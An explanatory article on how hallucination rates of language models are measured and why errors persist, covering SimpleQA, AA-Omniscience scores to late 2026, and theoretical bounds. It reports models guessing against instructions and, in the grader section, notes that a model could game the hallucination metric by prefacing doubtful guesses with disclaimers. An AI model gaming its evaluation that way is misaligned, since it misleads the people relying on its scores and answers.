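Benchmarks with known answers can catch the consistent errors that contradiction tests miss. But they cover only the questions written for them, whereas a contradiction test can run on any text a model produces. This makes benchmarks better for comparing models and contradiction tests better for checking a particular text. Comparing models across benchmarks is still difficult, because two benchmarks can measure different things under the name "hallucination rate".

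### Recall, faithfulness and long answers

In recall tests, a model answers short factual questions without being given any documents. Two examples are SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, and AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Both use the factual sense of hallucination, so an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the reference answer.

Faithfulness tests give a model a document and check whether its output follows from it. The software company Vectara has models summarise documents and uses a trained classifier to estimate how many summaries contain unsupported information. In the grounding part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, models answer requests using long documents, and other models judge the answers. A model that has learned few facts can do well on such tests because the document contains the facts it needs. Such a model could therefore have a hallucination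 rate of 2 percent on summaries and 50 percent on obscure questions.

Longer outputs are harder to score because they contain many claims. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, uses multi-turn conversations on subjects such as law and medicine. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test run by Artificial Analysis, models write legal documents from case files. The score for each task is the share of three judge models that find every criterion met, but it drops to zero if the document contains a material hallucination. A memo that satisfies two of the three judges scores 0.67, or 0 if it relies on an invented fact. This is a sensible way to grade legal work, but it does not give a hallucination rate, because an incomplete memo can also score low.

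With long answers, it also matters whether the rate counts claims or whole answers. Suppose 2 percent of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent. The probability that a document with 30 claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

The same model then has a hallucination rate of 2 percent per claim and 45 percent per document. In practice, errors tend to occur together, so fewer than 45 percent of documents would contain one, but the two rates would still differ greatly.

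### Four ways to count the same errors

Even for short answers, a hallucination rate can be calculated in several ways. SimpleQA sorts answers into right, wrong and declined. Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
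|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −51 | −4 |

Kalai and colleagues use the share of all questions that a model answers falsely as the hallucination rate. A company that sends a model thousands of questions can use this rate to estimate how many false answers to expect. Dividing false answers by the number of questions not answered correctly measures how often the model answers falsely instead of declining when it doesn't produce the right answer. The share of given answers that are false is more useful to someone who has just received an answer. By this measure gpt-5-thinking-mini looks much less reliable, because it declined more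 than half the questions and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank above the newer model. Out of every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. The newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unsuitable ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one correct answer, so the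 program narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 last changed, because the answer concerned a web page rather than the language. To make sure the questions were hard enough, it also tried them on models from several companies.

Outdated training data explain few of the errors, since fewer than 2 percent of the questions depend on information first published in 2025. The models have no tools or documents, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A wrong answer can therefore be a guess made against instructions or a falsehood that the model learned and repeats consistently, and the hallucination rate does not distinguish between the two.

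A grading model sorts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the three main measures are:

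accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first test. Even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

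Accuracy and hallucination rate together determine the net score. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then:

net score = 100 · (A − H · (1 − A))

At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Its net score was therefore 39 − 0.81 · 61, or about −10. It tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, but gave more wrong answers than right ones.

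The best model also depended on the subject. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall, at 4.8, and led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 did best on business questions, while Grok 4 led in health and in science. A hospital or law firm should therefore check the results for its own field before relying on the overall ranking.

### Knowing more and guessing more

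A model can answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still decline less often when it doesn't have the right answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, at about 53 percent, 14 points above Grok 4's. But Artificial Analysis (2025) also reported a hallucination rate of 88 percent, meaning that when the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time instead of declining.

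A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer errors, because the rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88 percent applied to 47 percent of the questions, so it answered about 41 of every 100 questions wrongly. GPT-5's rate of 81 percent applied to 61 percent of the questions, so it answered about 49 of every 100 wrongly.

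The rate can even rise because a model has learned something. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10/40, or 25 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong but declines only 10, so its rate rises to 10/20, or 50 percent.

A very low rate can be just as misleading when it is reported without the model's accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 percent. A model that small, with about a billion parameters, can probably answer very few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them. Declining is better than inventing answers, but a user would get little from it.

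### Scores in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version with 3,000 questions, having removed "saturated" ones, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
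| Accuracy, counting each model once | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | – |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

None of the models with the highest accuracy was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 of the other 32 incorrectly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Google's Carbon answered only about 59 correctly, but it got fewer than five wrong and declined to answer most of the rest. Someone who can check answers easily might prefer Fable, but Carbon is safer if nobody will check them.

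*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate in its headline. Carbon had the highest net score, but Argon, also from Google, had a lower hallucination rate. Argon was not among the top three net scores, so it answered at most about 49 percent of the questions correctly. The article also takes Carbon's score of 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. However, the test consists of hard questions, and most of the missing points come from questions that Carbon declined or answered only in part.

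With 3,000 questions, the standard error of these net scores is about one point, so small differences in the ranking, such as the two points between Opus and Fable, could be due to the choice of questions. Carbon's six-point lead is harder to explain by chance. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported later in November that Google had released Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order may already have changed.

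Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, rather than using the net score, and gives accuracy twice as much weight. A model that declined every question would get a third of the available credit, because its hallucination rate would be zero. A model that always gave a definite answer would need to get half the questions right to match that.

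### How rates have changed

Comparisons with 2023 are difficult because researchers have kept replacing their tests, and SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience came later. The original AA-Omniscience questions allow a comparison over almost a year. The table shows results per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers, and some of the rates and net scores, are calculated from published figures, so they can be off by about a point.

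| Model | Reported | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
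| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | autumn 2026 | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15% | 44 |

The leading models of late 2025 gave between 31 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those of autumn 2026 gave between 7 and 24, along with many more right answers. This large improvement would be hard to see from the hallucination rates alone, since Fable's 73 percent is well above Claude 4.1 Opus's 48 percent. Fable gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined more often.

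GPT-6 Astra and Argon had the same net score, but for every 100 questions Astra gave 12 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones than Argon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports a hallucination rate of 54 percent for Astra rather than Tom's Hardware's 51, perhaps for a different setting, but the higher rate would add only about one wrong answer per 100 questions.

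The rates did not fall steadily from one generation to the next. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, far below that of GPT-5, from 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was about 50 percent, 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57 percent, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.

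OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, its published report on the models' tests and risks, shows that both hallucinated more than the older o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate was 33 percent for o3, 48 percent for o4-mini and 16 percent for o1. But o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59 percent against 47. If these are shares of all questions, o3 answered about 92 percent of them and o1 only 63 percent, so o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1 and more wrong ones.

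On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 75 percent with o4-mini to 26 percent with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy also fell slightly, so almost all of the change came from declining to answer more often. Error rates can therefore fall because a model answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them, and a test can distinguish the two only if it reports right, wrong and declined answers separately.

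The results from version 1.1 are not comparable with those in the table. Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on the old questions and 4 percent on the new ones. Removing easy questions is unlikely to explain the drop, because it mostly removes right answers, which are not counted in the hallucination rate. The new set may differ from the old one in other ways, or Artificial Analysis may have tested Argon with different settings. Either way, the drop does not show that the model improved.

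### Faults in the tests

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong on two questions in 100. This would hardly matter for GPT-5, with 49 wrong answers, but it would account for almost half of the recorded errors for Carbon, which has fewer than five. One way to find wrong reference answers is to recheck the questions on which nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer.

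The selection of questions may also exaggerate the progress since 2025. The program kept questions that were hard for the models of that time, so they do not target the particular gaps of later models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

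Automated graders also make errors. The grading instructions from 2025 require a numerical answer to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. Another accepts 100.2 million for 100 million, while a third counts 28.1 million as only partially correct for 28 million. A grader that follows these examples could treat similar answers differently.

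The instructions also allow hedged guesses. In one example, a model's answer says that it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader has to count this as not attempted. That seems fair given the disclaimer, but a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by putting the same disclaimer before every doubtful guess, even though readers would still see the guesses and might remember them.

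Changing the grader can change scores even if the models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience, moved by less than a point with the change. But under the weights used in November, a 10-point change in a model's hallucination rate would move the index by only half a point. The small effect on the index is therefore weak evidence that hallucination rates stayed the same, and the new grader adds some uncertainty to comparisons between 2025 and autumn 2026.

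A model can also do well because its training data contained the test questions. To make this less likely, Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should do better on those than on the private ones. At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991 between the two scores. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, although an average over so many models could hide a few exceptions.

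When a model can search the web, a recall test instead measures how well it finds and reads a page, which is closer to how many people use a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that some models reach almost 100 percent on SimpleQA. They do not state whether those models could search the web, but search would help explain the gap between those scores and o4-mini's 24 percent. AA-Omniscience excludes search, so its rates probably overstate the errors that users of a chatbot with search would see on the same questions.

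Stored knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model has to know what to look for. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a user asks about "MCP", which clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence". It could then find accurate documents about the wrong subject and answer the question incorrectly while staying faithful to its sources.

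## Why hallucinations become rarer but are not expected to vanish

People who argue about whether hallucinations will disappear often mix up three claims: that hallucination rates are falling, that some errors will remain in practice, and that errors are unavoidable in principle.

Few people dispute that hallucinations have become rarer, but they disagree about how much. Kalai and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), write that rates have decreased substantially since the early models. In September 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* called the reduction since ChatGPT's release only moderate and far too small for serious business use. The large drop in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience since then weakens that complaint.

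Kalai and colleagues also hold the second claim. They argue that no model will ever be 100 percent accurate, because some questions cannot be answered. They also argue that common tests reward models for guessing at such questions. But they reject the third claim, because a model can decline to answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue instead from the theory of computation that hallucination cannot be eliminated. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, agree and add that larger models and more data cannot change this.

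### Why predicting text produces errors

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and avoid some of its faults (post-training). The main theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a base model should produce falsehoods even if every text it was trained on is true.

This needs a proof because some models never err. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no mistakes, and neither does one that recites a random training text. But neither model has learned the overall distribution of language, which is the goal of pretraining.

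The proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are erroneous. Half the items in the simpler task come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are erroneous texts picked at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If m is the share of items that the model then misjudges, its error rate when it writes text satisfies:

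error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and their share of the training distribution.

An invented example shows how the terms work. A training distribution consists of 1,000 birthday statements, one per person and all equally common. A model has learned 600 of the birthdays. For each of the other 400 people, it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 erroneous ones. The model accepts the 600 statements it has learned and rejects everything else, including 400 valid statements. These make up 20 percent of the items in the simpler task, so m is 0.2. The accepted statements have a total probability of 0.6 in both the model and the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is then:

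2 · 0.2 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 = 0.397

The model errs 39.9 percent of the time, by picking one of the 400 people and then one of the 364 wrong dates.

The factor of 2 arises in two ways. If the model accepts an erroneous text, it generates that text with a probability of more than 1/E, which is over twice the text's 1/(2E) share of the items in the simpler task. If it rejects valid texts, as in the example, a calibrated model must still assign their share of probability to rejected texts, almost all of which are false.

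The same model could avoid every error by writing "I don't know" for the other 400 birthdays instead of guessing. Its m would still be 0.2, but it would give a probability of 1 to texts that make up only 60 percent of the training distribution. This raises δ to 0.4 and brings the bound below zero. A base model can therefore avoid these errors only by departing from the distribution it was trained to match.

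Pretraining discourages that departure. It penalises a model for giving low probability to real training text, and Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this penalty when one scales the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together. The slope is zero where the penalty is at a minimum, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

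### Facts that appear only once

The size of the bound depends on how hard it is to tell valid texts from erroneous ones. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's summary of the research compares this to labelling photos of pets with the pets' birthdays instead of "cat" or "dog". Even a very good algorithm could not predict a new pet's birthday from its photo.

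For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues show that if, for example, 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many others are missing from it, and the model has to guess the missing ones. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a sample contains 10 million mentions of birthdays, 2 million of which concern people mentioned only once, Turing's method estimates about a 20 percent chance that the next mention will concern someone who is not in the sample. The argument does not assume that models forget facts they have seen only once.

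The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, subtracts some corrections. For birthdays it is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20 percent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 15.3 percent with 10 million examples and 18.9 percent with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so the bound cannot be made much stronger.

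"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, an example that shows why rare facts lead to contradictions. If a model knows nothing about a birthday and is equally likely to give any date, three answers will all differ about 99 percent of the time. Real models probably favour some dates, such as 1 January, but two answers will usually conflict as long as many dates have a reasonable probability. DeepSeek-V3 guessed against instructions even after post-training, so the later stages of training do not always teach a model to decline.

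When a falsehood is common in the training data, the model's answers about it rarely conflict. If nine in ten texts on a subject contain the same myth, a calibrated base model will repeat the myth in about nine in ten answers. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and leave it out of their formal analysis, though they note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. Contradictions are therefore most useful for finding errors about facts that the data barely cover, and least useful for finding errors that are common in the data.

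Some errors have neither cause. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because models process text in tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly, so a better model can avoid this kind of error without any new facts.

Models have often invented book and article references, which is harder to explain. Most publications appear many times in the training data, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so the share seen only once should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The share of facts seen once is therefore only a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher.

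The results depend on several assumptions:

| Assumption | If it does not hold |
|---|---|
| All training texts are true | The error rate will probably be higher |
| Every text is either valid or erroneous | The bound does not cover vague or partly true claims |
| There are far more erroneous texts than valid ones | The bound can become useless, as for yes-or-no questions, which need a separate theorem |
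| The model is calibrated (small δ) | A model can avoid errors by abstaining, for example after post-training |
| Users' questions have the same distribution as the prompts in the training data | The error rate will probably be higher |
| For facts seen once: each fact is random, independent of the others and written in only one way | If facts follow a pattern, a model may infer those it has never seen |

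The fifth assumption is the least realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A base model's training data are mostly web pages and books, not conversations with users. Users will see more errors than the 20 percent figure suggests if they ask about obscure people more often than those people appear in the data.

### Why models keep guessing after pretraining

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think this happens too rarely because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than refusing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a refusal has no chance.

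"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential language model benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, could give some, but its instructions may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

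Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and which version to release. If developers prefer versions with higher accuracy, they will tend to select models that guess. This explanation is plausible, and the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show that accuracy can favour the less reliable model. But nobody has measured how much of today's hallucination comes from this selection. The argument also explains only errors that a model makes when it is unsure, since no scoring system gives a model an incentive to decline when it is confident in a false answer.

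### Making a wrong answer cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − L · (1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than a refusal, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the test therefore has to set:

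L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed (t) | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.

Several American and Indian entrance exams have already deducted points for wrong answers, and the training rewards of 1, 0 and −1 described earlier are the same rule with a threshold of 50 percent. Telling the model the penalty before it answers is new. The same model can then guess in a quiz and be careful with a drug dose, so developers don't have to choose one level of caution for every use.

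The rule works only if the model can estimate its confidence well. If a model is 95 percent confident that William T. Freeman was born in 1955, it should answer even at the 90 percent threshold, and it will lose nine points because the year is wrong. Such penalties would reveal overconfidence and give developers a reason to correct it, but they don't give the model a way to identify its false beliefs.

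*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in April 2026 under a new title, and it differs considerably from the preprint. The published version uses the term "open rubric" for a test that states how it is scored, and adds an experiment with four models that is closely related to contradiction testing. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer otherwise.

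The table shows results per 100 questions when the prompt did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer counts are calculated from the published scores and can be off by about a point.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

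Comparing just two answers removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's, perhaps because that model had already declined about a third of the questions, including many it would otherwise have guessed. The check made every model less accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But if the scoring deducts more than about half a point for a wrong answer, all four models score higher with the check.

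The models also changed their behavior when the prompt stated the scoring. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models were still not cautious enough at penalties of three and nine points, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better to decline every question.

Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they replaced the check with a method in which the model chooses the better of its two answers and never declines to answer. That result shows that a second attempt can raise accuracy slightly, but it is not evidence that abstaining can. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which models would rank higher on a different test but not whether developers would then build more reliable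 ones.

The established benchmark AA-Omniscience already applies part of the proposal. Its net score penalizes wrong answers, but by one point in every subject, from medicine to literature. The larger goal of Kalai and colleagues is to change the main tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if most other scores reward guessing.

There is also an argument for keeping some tests as they are. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model that is careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty could still guess in ordinary conversations, and a test with a penalty the prompt doesn't mention would reveal this better.

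### Proofs that no model can always be right

Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination cannot be eliminated, whatever the training data or scoring. They treat a language model as a computer program that returns an output for every input, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct output for each. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

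They then use diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. List all the models in one column, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions in a row. Then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on:

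| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model is wrong about at least one question, however long the list of models becomes. A small change gives each model infinitely many errors. If models can give more than two answers, one can choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 3, for example, is then wrong about question 3 and every later question.

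The theorem also applies to a model that checks its own work, because the model and its checking procedure together form another program in the list. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by itself. Their conclusion covers chains of reasoning, and it covers the contradiction test if the generator acts as its own judge.

The argument is weakest where it moves from this invented world to the real one. In the proof, the correct answers depend on the models' outputs, whereas Freeman's birth year does not. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but a model could still be right about nearly everything people ask in this one. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real world, and they give examples of problems that exceed the computing power of current models. One is to list every string of a given length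 that uses only two letters. There are 1,024 strings of ten letters and about 1.1 trillion of forty, so any model with a limited running time must fail at some length. But a model that replies that the list is too long has not told the user anything false, and a list that breaks off is an error but not a plausible falsehood.

Mohsin and colleagues add problems that no program can solve, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which involves determining whether a given program will ever stop. If a model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, someone could store the correct answers for those in a table and use the model for all the others. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The proof assumes that the model always answers "stops" or "never stops", so it doesn't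 apply to a model that can answer "I don't know".

Their version of the diagonal argument for infinitely many errors contains a mistake. To decide which model to contradict on question k, they use the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Each model is therefore contradicted only once. The construction by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this problem, so the conclusion stands.

They also argue that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This is true, but it is not enough to predict which facts a model will lack. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people would need only about 8.5 gigabytes, not counting their names. The more serious limit for birthdays is that most never appear in the training data.

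### Saying only what is safe

Another theoretical result is a tradeoff between avoiding errors and being able to say many different things. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, on programs that see valid examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. For many families of languages, any program that goes beyond its examples will either generate something invalid or fail to cover everything valid.

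Suppose a program is given 4, 8, 16 and 32 and must produce more numbers that follow the same rule, which could be powers of two or multiples of four. If it produces only numbers that fit both rules, such as 64, it will never produce 12, which might also be valid. If it produces 12, it may be wrong. Seeing 12 among the examples would settle which of these two rules applies, but with infinitely many possible rules, there can always be another that fits all the examples so far.

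For a chatbot, the safe choice corresponds to giving only well-established facts and declining to answer anything else. This would reduce both errors and contradictions, but users would lose many correct answers about less familiar subjects. The theory establishes that such a choice exists for these families of languages, but does not measure how many correct answers a real model would have to give up.

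### Why unavoidable errors may not matter

Kalai and colleagues answer the impossibility claim with a simple system that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to anything these don't cover. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. It is far less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that errors are avoidable if the designers restrict what the system will answer. The same approach is practical for a narrow service, such as one that only reports train times from an official timetable.

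Xu and colleagues accept more of this than their title suggests. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but one that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. They add that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database or search engine. They doubt only whether such aids will work on a large enough scale. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts their theorem and concludes that developers should use outside sources and human oversight to reduce and manage hallucinations, rather than expect to eliminate them.

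*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) offers a different reply. It grants that a model may be wrong about infinitely many inputs, but argues that how often users encounter those inputs is what matters to them. If half of all requests are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3 and so on, a model that is wrong about every question from 21 onward would give users a wrong answer only about once in a million requests.

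The paper proves that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is and whichever questions people ask. It concludes that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. The proof shows only that such data and such an algorithm exist, not that anyone could realistically prepare them. Nobody could prepare such data for private birthdays, because most of these dates are not public and new people are born every day.

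Hallucinations are likely to become rarer still, but not to disappear. Larger and better training sets cover more facts, search supplies many of the missing ones, and tests that penalise wrong answers would give developers more reason to make models cautious. But even a perfectly calibrated model will make errors if it answers questions it is uncertain about.

To see how many, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is 99 percent confident in 600 of its answers, 80 percent confident in 200 and 30 percent confident in the other 200, and at each level its confidence equals the share of answers that are correct.

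| Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 814 | 186 | 0 |
| 50% | 754 | 46 | 200 |
| 90% | 594 | 6 | 400 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from zero to 50 percent avoids 140 errors and loses 60 right answers. Going from 50 to 90 percent avoids only 40 more errors and loses 160 more right answers. To avoid the last six errors, the model would have to withhold 594 right answers. Few users would want that, so a well-designed model would keep making these errors until better data or a search made it more certain.
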